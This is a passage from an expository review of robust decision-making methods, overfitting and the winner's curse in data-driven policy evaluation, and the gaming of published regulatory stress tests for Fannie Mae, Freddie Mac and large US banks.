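Searching on one scenario was clearly the worst of the three designs, but robust optimization and multi-scenario search are harder to rank. Every plan from robust optimization remained after the pooling, but the multi-scenario sets had larger hypervolumes, partly because they contained many more plans. Under all three designs, yearly rules, which can respond when pollution rises faster than it would in the reference lake, were more robust than static plans.

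For the ten-year rules, the multi-scenario plans unexpectedly did better than those from robust optimization on pollution and reliability, but worse on utility. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 search scenarios probably biased the optimization toward larger releases, which destroyed the lake in more of the 10,000 test scenarios. If so, the optimization overfitted to a lucky sample, since the standard error of a plan's measured robustness can be as large as 7 percentage points with 50 scenarios, compared with half a point with 10,000.

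The experiment can't confirm this explanation. The multi-scenario search used deliberately difficult scenarios, which would favor cautious plans even if the 50 scenarios were perfectly representative. Bartholomew and Kwakkel repeated the optimization with different random seeds, but always on the same 50 scenarios, so the repetitions show how much the results vary with the algorithm's randomness but not with the choice of scenarios. A second search on 50 new scenarios would distinguish between the two explanations.

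### The price of robustness

The performance that a planner gives up in a particular scenario to do well across many is called the price of robustness, a term from Bertsimas and Sim (2004). Bartholomew and Kwakkel measured it by comparing the hypervolumes of the plans' actual results in individual scenarios. In the reference scenario they found:

| Search design | Static plan | Ten-year rule | Yearly rule |
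|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario | 0.283 | 0.348 | 0.361 |
| Five separate scenarios | 0.268 | 0.303 | 0.325 |
| Robustness over 50 scenarios | 0.053 | 0.250 | 0.237 |

The multi-scenario search lost between 5 and 13 percent here, and robust optimization lost between 28 and 81 percent. In this scenario, adaptive rules seem to reduce the performance given up for robustness, but the results differed in the other scenarios. In one of them, the ten-year rules from robust optimization had a hypervolume of 0.009, against 0.194 for the multi-scenario rules. There were exceptions, such as a scenario in which the static plans from robust optimization scored 0.454, against 0.284 for the multi-scenario plans. From all the scenarios together, Bartholomew and Kwakkel concluded that adaptive rules improve robustness but do not clearly reduce the performance given up for it.

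These figures probably overstate the loss. Robust optimization produced only 6 to 22 plans of each kind, and a small set tends to cover less volume. The optimization also counted only whether a plan met its targets, so a utility of 0.76 scored the same as a utility of 1.5, and the search did not favor the higher value. Some of the loss therefore comes from the scoring method and would remain even if the search used a perfect sample of futures.

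For static plans, one run of robust optimization needed 15 million simulations, compared with 2.5 million for the multi-scenario search and 500,000 for the single-scenario search. Bartholomew and Kwakkel recommend the multi-scenario search in general, and robust optimization for static plans when robustness is the clear priority.

### Choosing a few scenarios to search on

If planners can run only a few searches, they have to decide which scenarios to use. In *Incorporating deeply uncertain factors into the many objective search process*, Watson and Kasprzyk (2017) stress-tested an initial set of water plans for the Lower Rio Grande Valley of Texas, identified the conditions in which the plans failed, and ran new searches on scenarios with those conditions. They tried several selections of severe scenarios to show how the selection affects the resulting plans. Planners who use this method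 then need fresh scenarios to test the new plans.

Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, raise three objections to this way of choosing scenarios. Stress tests identify parameter ranges, so picking exact values within them is subjective. The method focuses on severe cases and ignores variety. It can also depend on the weaknesses of one plan, although other plans may fail in quite different conditions.

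Their alternative begins with five random release plans for the lake, each simulated in the same 500 scenarios. Of these 2,500 runs, they kept the 206 in which all four objectives were in the worse half of their range of results. They called these policy-relevant. They then examined every possible set of four, more than 72 million in all, and chose the set with the highest diversity:

diversity = ½ × smallest distance between any two + ½ × average distance.

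The distances compare results on the four objectives, not parameter values. Including the smallest distance discourages near-duplicates. If all six distances in a set are 0.6, its diversity is 0.6. If five are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the average rises to 0.68 but the diversity falls to 0.39.

Eker and Kwakkel searched for static plans in the reference scenario and in each of the four chosen scenarios. After discarding plans with low reliability, they re-evaluated the remaining 50 on 1,000 scenarios. The plans from the four chosen scenarios offered a wider range of trade-offs. They were also generally more robust, except on peak pollution under one of the two robustness measures.

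Eker and Kwakkel also searched with four scenarios picked at random, which is the most important comparison for judging the selection method. The random scenarios produced 53 plans with acceptable reliability, compared with 37 from the chosen scenarios. In each group, one plan was in the better half on all four objectives under one robustness measure, and two plans were under the other. The careful selection therefore brought little benefit, and most of the improvement seems to have come from searching in more than one scenario. However, they tried only one random set, and another might have done worse. Selection by baseline regret was more useful in the California reservoir study, where 13 scenarios did about as well as 50.

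### Searching on all the scenarios at once

In a multi-scenario search, a plan can be excellent in its own scenario and terrible in the other four. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2021), in *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty*, avoid this by treating each objective in each scenario as a separate goal. Four objectives in five scenarios make 20 goals. The planner sets a desired level for each, and the algorithm minimizes

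the largest value, over all 20 goals, of weight × (result − desired level),

where lower results are better, plus a small term that breaks ties. Different desired levels lead to different plans, and Shavazipour and colleagues used 50 sets of levels to produce 50 static plans. Unlike a robustness score that averages over scenarios, this method shows the planner where a gain in one scenario costs something in another.

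They tested these plans on 1,000 random scenarios, alongside plans from earlier studies. The best new plan kept reliability above 0.95 in 76.9 percent of the scenarios, compared with 63.7 percent for the best of Eker and Kwakkel's plans and 63.4 percent for the best plan from an earlier single-scenario search.

Shavazipour and colleagues also calculated the highest reliability that any plan could achieve in each of the 1,000 new scenarios. In 231 of them, no plan could exceed 0.95, because the lake tips almost regardless of what the town does. A plan could therefore exceed 0.95 in at most 76.9 percent of the scenarios, and their best plan, found by a search on five scenarios, achieved exactly that.

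In the lake problem, it is easy to find a plan that works across scenarios when only one objective matters. The best plan for reliability in every scenario is to release as little as possible, and the best plan for utility is to release as much as possible. The best plan depends on the scenario only when the town wants to balance the two, because the safe release then depends on b and the other parameters. Shavazipour and colleagues found little conflict between scenarios on any single objective, and they call the lake problem ill-suited to studying such trade-offs. Good results on the lake problem may therefore not carry over to problems in which different futures require opposite decisions.

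They also repeated the search with 1, 5, 9 and 50 scenarios. Larger ensembles generally produced plans with more robust reliability, pollution and inertia, but less robust utility. They did not attribute this to the number of scenarios alone. With 50 scenarios there are 200 goals, and 50 sets of desired levels cannot cover all possible trade-offs between them. They concluded that, for this problem, the choice of desired levels matters more than the number of scenarios.

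### Crewing Australian submarines

In *Multi-objective robust decision-making approach to a joint problem under deep uncertainty*, Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah (2026) compared two of the designs on a more detailed problem. Their hypothetical case follows the Royal Australian Navy's planned move from six diesel submarines to eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s. A plan sets the number of recruits and controls how quickly sailors and officers move between duties and ranks. The rates at which people leave and the delivery dates of the new submarines are uncertain. The two objectives are to keep as many submarines as possible in operation and to spend little on surplus staff.

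The single-scenario search used best estimates for all parameters and took about 24 hours of processor time. Robust optimization used 25 scenarios and took about 225 hours. It maximized the 10th percentile of submarine availability, a level that the plan exceeds in about 90 percent of scenarios, and minimized the 90th percentile of cost.

Turan and colleagues then tested all the plans on the same 20,000 scenarios. They called a plan robust if it kept an average of at least five submarines in operation in at least 80 percent of them. Only 6 of the 28 plans from the single-scenario search passed, while all 29 from robust optimization did. None of those 29 fell below five submarines in any scenario. This is a strong result for a search on 25 scenarios, especially since the 10th percentile of 25 values depends on only the two or three worst.

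The best estimates explain part of the difference. All 16 departure rates in the reference scenario are below the middle of their ranges, and four are at the lowest value allowed. The single-scenario search therefore optimized plans for a navy that loses few people, and most of the test scenarios were harsher. A search on one scenario from the middle of the ranges would show how much of the failure came from using a single scenario and how much from using an optimistic one.

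The pass rate is low partly because it also counts plans that save money by keeping fewer submarines running. A navy that needs five submarines would reject those plans after re-evaluation and choose among the six that passed. The search that used less computation found usable plans, though fewer than robust optimization did.

### Fresh scenarios from the same ranges

In nearly all of these comparisons, the test scenarios played no part in the search.

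| Study | Search scenarios | Test scenarios | Were the test scenarios fresh? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartholomew and Kwakkel | 1, 5 or 50 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Eker and Kwakkel | 1 or 4 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Shavazipour and colleagues | 1, 5, 9 or 50 | 1,000 | Yes, except that up to 41 of the 50 search scenarios may also be in the test |
| Turan and colleagues | 1 or 25 | 20,000 | Yes |

Any overlap could change a plan's measured robustness by at most 4.1 percentage points, and it does not affect the 76.9 percent result, which came from the search on five scenarios. With a test this large, picking the best plan after re-evaluation overstates its robustness only slightly. If the 10,000 scenarios were independent draws, the bound based on counting plans would limit the overstatement for the best of 291 plans to about 2.3 percentage points, with 99 percent confidence.

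But in all four studies the test scenarios came from the same model and parameter ranges as the search, so the robustness figures depend on the limits the researchers chose for those ranges. Shavazipour and colleagues found that plans rarely failed on reliability when b was above 0.3, but more than half of the usual range for b is below that. Raising the lower limit for b from 0.1 to 0.2 would make every plan look more reliable. The model also keeps b constant for 100 years, so adding test scenarios would not show how a plan performs if the lake gradually loses its ability to clean itself.

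The submarine study has a similar limit. Turan and colleagues found that changes in delivery dates had almost no effect on submarine availability, but they allowed each vessel to arrive at most two quarters early or late, so none of their 20,000 scenarios includes a delay of five years.

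## Policies judged by a model fitted to the same data

In the lake and submarine studies, researchers could simulate any plan in any scenario. But a hospital choosing treatments, or an agency deciding where refugees will live, often has only records of what it did for each person and what happened next. Analysts fit a model to these records to predict how each person would respond to each treatment. They then search for the policy with the best predicted results, where a policy is a rule that assigns treatments based on characteristics such as age and education.

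The records don't show counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to the same person under a different treatment. In model-based evaluation, analysts fill in these outcomes with a model's predictions, often from the same model they used to search for a policy.

### A large gain when no treatment matters

Suppose an agency sorts refugees into 20 types and can send each type to any of ten towns. Every refugee has a 30 percent chance of finding work in any town. The agency has records of 21 people of each type in each town, and its model predicts that future arrivals will find work at the rate observed for their type in the town where they are sent. These rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

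For each type, the agency picks the town with the highest estimated rate. The highest of ten estimates is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the model predicts that about 45 percent of refugees will find work. The agency reports that employment will rise by half, but the real gain is zero. The optimizer's curse applies to each of the 20 types, and averaging over them doesn't remove the error, because the agency picked an overestimated town for nearly all of them.

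The agency could expose this false gain by choosing towns using half of the records and calculating employment rates from the other half, where the chosen towns would average 30 percent. This works because each group's observed rate is an unbiased estimate of its true rate. But real models use many more characteristics, so most combinations of person and town have few records or none. The models then have to extrapolate from other people, and those fitted to the two halves can make the same mistake.

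### How published studies defend their gains

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* includes a survey of the journal *Management Science*. The researchers found 875 papers from 2015 to 2024 with keywords on estimation and optimization. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 111, which the researchers then read in full. Of these, 55 fitted a model to data, optimized a decision with it and reported an improvement. In 53 of the 55, the evaluation was also model-based, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to optimize the decision and to evaluate it.

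Many of the 53 papers offered no justification for this. The others mostly relied on the following checks:

| Reason for trusting the predicted gain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the model predicts recorded outcomes well | 25 (47%) |
| Stability: the gain barely changes across subsamples of the data | 19 (36%) |
| Calibration: among people with a predicted 30 percent chance, about 30 percent succeed | 7 (13%) |
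| A separate evaluation model, trained on held-out data | 4 (8%) |

The survey covers one journal and only papers that seemed to present an improvement as a main result, so the practice may be rarer or more common elsewhere. It also counts how many papers used the practice, not how many reported false gains, so some of the 53 gains may be real.

### Why these checks can miss a false gain

The paper's proof that a nearly perfect model can recommend a worthless treatment uses a single dose between 0 and 1. Suppose the benefit rises steadily from 0 at dose 0 to 100 at dose 0.99, then falls to 0 at dose 1. Past doses were drawn uniformly at random from that range. The model is the best-fitting straight line through zero, which predicts a benefit of 99.5 times the dose and explains about 96 percent of the variation in benefit. The optimizer picks dose 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 99.5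 but the real benefit is 0.

The line looks accurate because only 1 percent of past doses fall in the region where the benefit drops. Those few cases also have little effect on calibration measured over broad groups of predictions. With enough data, every sample gives nearly the same line. A separate evaluation model of the same form has the same slope, so it also predicts a benefit of 99.5 at dose 1.

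A more flexible model could learn the drop, but flexible models need regularization to avoid overfitting, and regularization can also produce a false gain. Suppose nearly all refugees go to town B and only a few go to town A. Each person's outcome is 10 times a skill score in either town, and the scores have mean zero and standard deviation 1. The model has one coefficient for the effect of skill in both towns and another for any extra effect in town B. Because almost everyone lives in B, the records are enough to estimate that the two coefficients sum to about 10, but they give little information about how to divide that sum.

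Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is 100 for the true values, 10 and 0, but only 50 for 5 and 5, so the fitted coefficients are close to 5 and 5. For a person with a score of −1, the model predicts an outcome of −10 in B and −5 in A. The optimizer therefore sends everyone with a negative score to A, for a predicted average gain of about 2 per person, but the real gain is zero. A model trained on separate records would have similar coefficients, so it would appear to confirm the gain. With enough people from town A in the data, the model would learn the true coefficients and the false gain would disappear.

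### When splitting the data works

Model-based evaluation works with split data if the predictions are unbiased for every combination of person and treatment that the policy may choose, and if the policy is independent of the evaluation model and the evaluation data. The most effective version uses four separate samples: one to fit a model for the search, one to optimize the policy, one to fit an evaluation model, and one to evaluate the policy.

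Cross-fitting could work in the simulations by Berman and colleagues because a company that shows everyone the same web page needs only the average for each version, and that average is unbiased. Unbiased predictions are much harder to get for a policy that treats people differently based on many characteristics.

Analysts don't need unbiased predictions if past treatments were random and they know each person's probability of getting each treatment. Any treatment the policy chooses must have had a probability above zero, and the policy must not depend on the test outcomes. Analysts can then use inverse probability weighting (IPW) on held-out records:

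estimated value = (1/N) × sum of (outcome / probability of the treatment received),

where N is the number of people in the test and the sum includes only those whose actual treatment matches the policy's choice. A person who had a 5 percent chance of going to the matching town counts as 20 people. The estimate is unbiased, but it can be very noisy when few people match.

Augmented IPW usually reduces the noise by combining this method with a model. It averages the following quantity over everyone in the test:

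prediction for the policy's choice + (outcome − prediction) / probability,

where the second term applies only to people whose treatment matches. In the two-town example, people with a score of −1 who really went to A have outcomes 5 below their predictions, so the second term cancels the false gain on average. An inaccurate model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### False and real gains in refugee matching

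In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed using predicted employment to assign refugees to locations in the United States, and reported large gains, which they estimated with a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* tested their method in a simulation with 43 locations, using models trained on 33,000 simulated refugees to assign another 1,000. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal component and a location component. Since every location had a fixed number of places, a new assignment could change who was likely to find work but not the expected number of people employed.

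In a simulation that the researchers designed so that no assignment could help, the 2018 method still reported a gain of around 60 percent. Retraining the model on resampled data reduced the false gain but did not eliminate it. IPW was unbiased, but its estimates varied too much to be useful with so few people spread over so many locations. The researchers caution that a simulation built this way does not prove the real assignments ineffective.

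The real data gave a more favorable result. After receiving this critique, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the 2018 assignments with methods that use real outcomes to correct or replace the model (*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*). The employment rate under the actual assignments was 33.7 percent.

| Evaluation method | Estimated gain (percentage points) | 95 percent interval |
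|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | none |
| IPW | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented IPW | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented IPW, using the share of matches in each location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues found no evidence that the curse had produced the original gain. But the intervals are wide and all include a gain of 5 points, so the real gain could be less than half what the model predicted. On data from 2016 with a different type of model, the model-based gain was 8.4 points, compared with 4.3 from IPW and 8.5 from augmented IPW. When they assigned the 2016 refugees in order of arrival, the model gave 6.8 points and the other methods gave 8.0 to 11.3.

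They suggest that regularization made their models' estimates conservative. Regularization pulls predictions toward the average, so a model may detect which towns suit which people but underestimate how much the match matters. In the two-town example, regularization had the opposite effect because it created a false difference between the towns. Its effect on the reported gain therefore depends on the model and the data.

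### A benchmark of targeting rules

An evaluation can be too optimistic if the policy was optimized on the test outcomes, even when the probabilities are known. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured this effect for rules that treat a fixed share of people, chosen by highest estimated benefit. In the benchmark, Li optimized each rule and evaluated it with augmented IPW on the same data.

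| Dataset | Source of the outcomes | Average bias, as a share of the policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Simulation | +23.6% |
| IHDP | Simulation, with real people's characteristics | +6.9% |
| Hillstrom | Randomized marketing trial | 0.0% |
| Jobs | Randomized trial | −0.2% |
| Lenta | Randomized marketing trial | −3.8% |

Two of the five datasets had an upward bias of more than 2 percent, which Li counts as material. Six further simulations, all using the characteristics of the people in IHDP, had upward biases of 5.9 to 39.4 percent.

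Li attributes the optimistic estimates to continuous outcomes, which a model can overfit, whereas the three trials have yes-or-no outcomes. The two groups of datasets also differ in other ways, and the benchmark can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of outcome type. The true value is known exactly in the simulations but only estimated in the trials. Hillstrom and Lenta are also much larger than IHDP, which has 672 people. Jobs had only 132 to 203 usable records, so noise could hide a moderate bias there.

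The benchmark also tested a common remedy, which keeps the policy fixed but trains the prediction model on other records. This increased the bias by 16 to 36 percent in the eight simulated settings. To see why, suppose a policy selects a person partly because luck raised her recorded outcome by 10 points, and her treatment had a probability of one half. A model trained on her record might include 6 of those points in its prediction. Augmented IPW then counts the 6 once and the other 4 twice, for an error of 14. A model trained on other people's records includes none of the points, so augmented IPW counts all 10 twice, for an error of 20.

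Learning the policy itself on one part of the data and testing it on another worked much better. It reduced the bias by 92 percent on the synthetic dataset, 69 percent on IHDP and 58 to 82 percent in the other simulations. Strictly, this method measures how well the learning procedure works, because each part of the data produces a slightly different policy. The estimates were still much closer to the true value of the policy learned from all the data than the original estimates were.

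Li also found that IPW depends heavily on knowing the treatment probabilities. Its error exceeded 10 percent in 6.3 percent of the settings tested when the probabilities were exact, and in between 37 and 63 percent of settings when they were estimated, although the probabilities in this benchmark were unusually hard to estimate. Using estimated probabilities had almost no effect on augmented IPW.

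### Correcting the score without a test set

Splitting leaves less data for choosing a policy, so some researchers instead estimate the bias and subtract it. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, do this for problems where the planner minimizes average cost and can calculate what any decision would have cost for each data point. With n data points,

corrected cost = average cost on the sample + (1/n) × average of (pull × sensitivity).

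The pull is how strongly a data point moves the chosen plan, and the sensitivity is how much that movement lowers the cost at the same point. The seller described earlier had an average cost of 0.9v on ten sampled demands and 1.1v on new ones. The correction adds 0.18v on average, which gives an estimate of 1.08v.

This method requires only one optimization, while leaving out one data point at a time requires another for each of the n points. In a test with 40 assets and 100 data points, it identified the best setting for a distributionally robust portfolio. The method requires a smooth enough problem, a reasonably large sample, and data drawn independently from the true distribution. Linear problems need an extra smoothing step.

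*Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) develops a correction for linear problems with many uncertain quantities and little data on each. In the paper's example, a planner can accept or reject each of 100 projects, of which 14 are worth 1 and the rest −1. The planner has only three noisy measurements of each project and accepts those with a positive average.

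The accepted projects appear to be worth 18.36 in total but are really worth 2.97. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates −1.86, because a plan based on only two measurements per project would lose money. Gupta and colleagues instead estimate how fast the winning score rises as the measurements become noisier, and use this to calculate how much of the score is due to noise. Their estimate of the projects' real value is 2.95. The method assumes that the measurements are unbiased and have roughly normal errors, so it wouldn't correct the bias in the two-town model.

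### Searching for gains that will pass a later test

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, change the search instead of correcting its score. Their method considers both the predicted gain and

expected z-score = predicted gain / standard error of the later IPW estimate.

A higher z-score makes a statistically significant result more likely. The method therefore favors policies closer to the original random assignment, because more of the test data will match them. It may give several treatments some probability instead of always giving a person the treatment with the best predicted outcome.

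One test of the new method used data from a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the best predicted result would increase the vaccination rate by 20 percent. Inverse probability weighting on held-out patients estimated an increase of 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant. The new method produced a policy with a similar estimated increase that was significant at the 95 percent level.

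The new policy was therefore easier to verify but had about the same estimated benefit. Its model-based forecasts were still far too high, so it needed the held-out test as much as the original policy did. The method could also pass over a better policy because the available data can't test that policy precisely.

### What a second simulator can detect

A planner who checks a plan on a second simulator faces the same problem as an analyst with a separate evaluation model. Among the 100 plans described earlier, about half of the winner's score of 3.5 was error, so the plan was worth only 1.8. Suppose a second simulator has errors of the same size, and their correlation with the first simulator's errors is r. On average, its score for the winner is

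1.8 × (1 + r).

If the errors are unrelated, the second simulator gives the true value of 1.8. If their correlation is 0.5, it gives about 2.7, which removes only half of the overstatement. If the errors are identical, it gives 3.5 again.

Two simulators can have closely related errors even if different teams built them. If two reservoir simulators use the same faulty evaporation formula, a plan that keeps the lake too full will pass both tests. Planners need to compare the data and assumptions behind the simulators, especially for the conditions in which the plan gets its advantage. They can also try the recommended decision on a small scale. In the dose example, treating one patient at dose 1 would reveal a failure that would stay hidden if planners fitted another straight line to a million past records.

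## Published stress tests for mortgage lenders and banks

A stress test estimates how much a financial firm would lose in a hypothetical crisis. Regulators use the result to decide how much capital the firm needs. Capital is a firm's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before the firm becomes insolvent. Because capital is expensive, firms have a reason to look for a balance sheet that does well in the test. If the regulator publishes the test, a firm can use the regulator's model as its simulator and the regulator's scenarios as its search ensemble.

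### The test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee US home mortgages from other lenders. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The test took effect in the third quarter of 2002. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, studied why the test gave no warning of the firms' collapse in 2008.

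Each quarter, OFHEO put the firms' existing mortgages through a simulated ten-year crisis. House prices followed the path they had taken in a group of southern states from 1984 to 1993. Interest rates either rose or fell sharply during the first year and then stayed at the new level. A statistical model predicted how many borrowers would default or repay early, based on features such as the loan's age and its size relative to the home's value. OFHEO calculated the resulting income and losses. Each firm needed enough capital to stay solvent for all ten years, whether rates rose or fell, plus 30 percent for management and operations risk.

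OFHEO's stress test had only two scenarios, both with the same house prices. The 1992 law specified the interest rate movements and required OFHEO to describe the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. OFHEO published every scenario, equation and parameter.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported capital far above the stress-test requirement in all 24 quarters up to June 30, 2008. On September 6, 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the US Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion. The earlier results were slightly less reassuring than they looked. OFHEO had made Fannie Mae correct its accounts in 2005, and the revised figures put its 2003 capital almost exactly at the stress-test requirement and its 2002 and 2003 capital below a separate legal minimum.

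### Why the test missed the losses

Frame and colleagues rebuilt the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75 percent of the firms' business. They compared OFHEO's original default model with a version they re-estimated every quarter on the latest seven years of data. Another version added credit scores, the borrower's income documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. For each version, they calculated when the projected loss would have exceeded 0.45 percent of the loans, the legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees.

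| Default model | Above 0.45% with OFHEO's house prices | Above 0.45% with actual prices from late 2006 | Projected loss in September 2008, OFHEO's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with added information | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 | 3.70% |

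The evidence is strongest for the outdated model, which OFHEO had fitted to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated. At the end of 2007, about 2 percent of the loans were defaulting within two years, while the original model predicted about 0.5 percent. Frame and colleagues gave the model the actual house prices and interest rates for this comparison, so the scenario cannot explain the difference. Re-estimating the model cut its post-2006 errors by about half. A loan for more than 90 percent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60 percent in the older data, and 16 times as likely by the end of 2008.

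The house-price path was also too mild. Prices fell 11 percent from their peak in OFHEO's scenario and almost 18 percent in reality. OFHEO's path rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default. Using the actual path would have produced the warning most of a year or more earlier. This calculation uses hindsight, because national house-price records contained no comparable fall. Frame and colleagues don't think the mild scenario proves that the test was badly designed, since making the firms withstand a scenario so extreme that they could never fail might cost more than it was worth.

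Another problem was that the test covered only the loans a firm already had. More than half of the firms' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even with the best model and the actual house prices, the test implied that the firms could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

There is much less evidence that the firms adapted to the test. Frame and colleagues argue that publishing the test reduced the firms' incentive to invest in their own risk management and would have let them take risks that the model captured poorly, but they did not test whether the firms did either. Some of the data fit the idea. OFHEO's model ignored credit scores and income documentation, and the credit score at the tenth percentile of new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. The recorded share of new loans with little income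 documentation rose from almost zero to 10 percent in 2003, though lenders may just have begun reporting it.

Other results count against gaming as the main cause. Adding credit scores and documentation to the model barely improved its forecasts. Most of the improvement came from adding unemployment and county house prices, which the firms did not control. The stress test also rarely determined how much capital the firms had to hold. Freddie Mac's stress-test requirement stayed below 2 percent of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its legal minimum was between 3 and 4.5 percent, so lowering the stress-test requirement further would not have let the firm hold less capital.

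Publication may have done more harm by discouraging updates, because each change to the model would have needed a new round of rulemaking. However, keeping the model secret might not have solved this problem. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and the two firms it regulated spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007. Frame and colleagues think OFHEO's staff would have been reluctant to make changes that hurt the firms.

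### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took part in its first big stress test in 2009, during the financial crisis. The test covered 19 institutions, ten of which had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), a speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who previously led its bank supervision, describes how the tests developed. The tests later became annual and now apply to banking companies with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

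For each test, the Federal Reserve writes a hypothetical recession in which unemployment must peak at 10 percent or higher. This minimum keeps the test from becoming too easy when the economy is strong. Banks supply detailed data on their loans and other assets, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to project their losses, income and capital over about two years.

The result matters because of a rule from 2020 called the stress capital buffer. Regulators measure capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, in which riskier assets count for more. On top of its basic requirement, a bank must hold

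buffer = projected fall in the capital ratio + one year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent.

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in the test, and its planned dividends equal 0.5 percent of those assets, so its buffer is 3.5 percent, or $35 billion. If the bank rearranges its assets so that the projected fall is 2 points, the buffer drops to 2.5 percent, which frees $10 billion. Reducing the projected loss further would not lower the buffer, because 2.5 percent is the minimum. The incentive to game the test is therefore strongest for banks with large projected losses. Barr notes that the biggest banks with a lot of trading have routinely had results above the minimum.

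Before October 2025, the Federal Reserve published the scenarios, a general description of its models each year, and the results for each bank. It kept the complete equations and coefficients confidential and did not invite comments on draft scenarios. Barr defends this arrangement by comparing full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance."

### Predictable results and recession hedges

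Stress test results can be predictable even when the models are confidential. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published results of four rounds of tests, beginning with 2009. For banks tested in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. *The Fed Stress Tests Have Become Too Predictable*, an article in American Banker, attributes the predictability partly to more stable models and bank balance sheets. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more diverse scenarios.

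The correlation could be high even if banks had not learned to game the test, because large banks tend to have larger dollar losses every year and a bank whose loans change little should get a similar result. But a bank that can predict its result can also estimate how changing its assets would affect that result, even without seeing the equations.

The banks' main complaint was nearly the opposite, that their capital requirements changed too much from year to year. Requirements can be volatile even when projected losses are highly correlated from one year to the next. Suppose the projected losses of three banks are $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion one year, and $15 billion, $30 billion and $45 billion the next. The two sets are perfectly correlated, but each bank's loss has risen by half. Projected income also affects the buffer.

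Barr's account of "macro hedges" gives more direct evidence of gaming. Some banks began using these short-term contracts, which would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test, in the late 2010s. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

The hedges would have given much less protection in a real recession because they were fitted to the timing of the test scenario. Suppose a bank buys a three-month contract that pays $2 billion if share prices halve. If prices halve in the test scenario while the contract is in force, the bank's projected loss shrinks by $2 billion. But if prices fall over 18 months, the contract may expire before they have halved, and the next one will cost far more because investors can see the recession coming.

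Barr, a former head of supervision, says that supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges. His account is not a study, and he does not name the banks or give the total effect on their capital. But the hedges show that keeping the models secret was not enough to prevent gaming, because banks only needed to know that the scenario would be a deep recession.

It is harder to tell whether a bank has chosen its loans to suit the test. A bank that stops making a type of loan that does badly in the scenario may simply have become safer, which is what regulators want. Researchers would have to compare projected and actual losses on the loans that banks added in response to the test. If actual losses were far above the projections, especially if the gap was larger than on loans the banks already held, that would suggest the banks had moved into types of lending where the model underestimated losses.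 But for loans made in good years, these errors may not become apparent until the next recession.

### The dispute over publishing the models

In December 2024, banking trade associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish drafts of its models and scenarios for public comment. The Federal Reserve had announced that month that it would do so. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* reports that the board voted 6–1 in October 2025 for proposals to make the change, with Barr opposed. It also reports that the Federal Reserve published the models' equations, variables and coefficients. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes two proposals, one covering the models and a process for annual comments, and the other covering the scenarios for the 2026 test.

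The case for publication rests largely on due process. A bank may have to hold billions of dollars of extra capital because of a model it cannot examine. In the example above, an error that adds one point to the projected loss raises the bank's capital requirement by $10 billion, and the bank may be unable to find the error without the equations. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticized the tests for limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Waller (2025) made the related point that the public needs to see how the Federal Reserve calculates such an important requirement.

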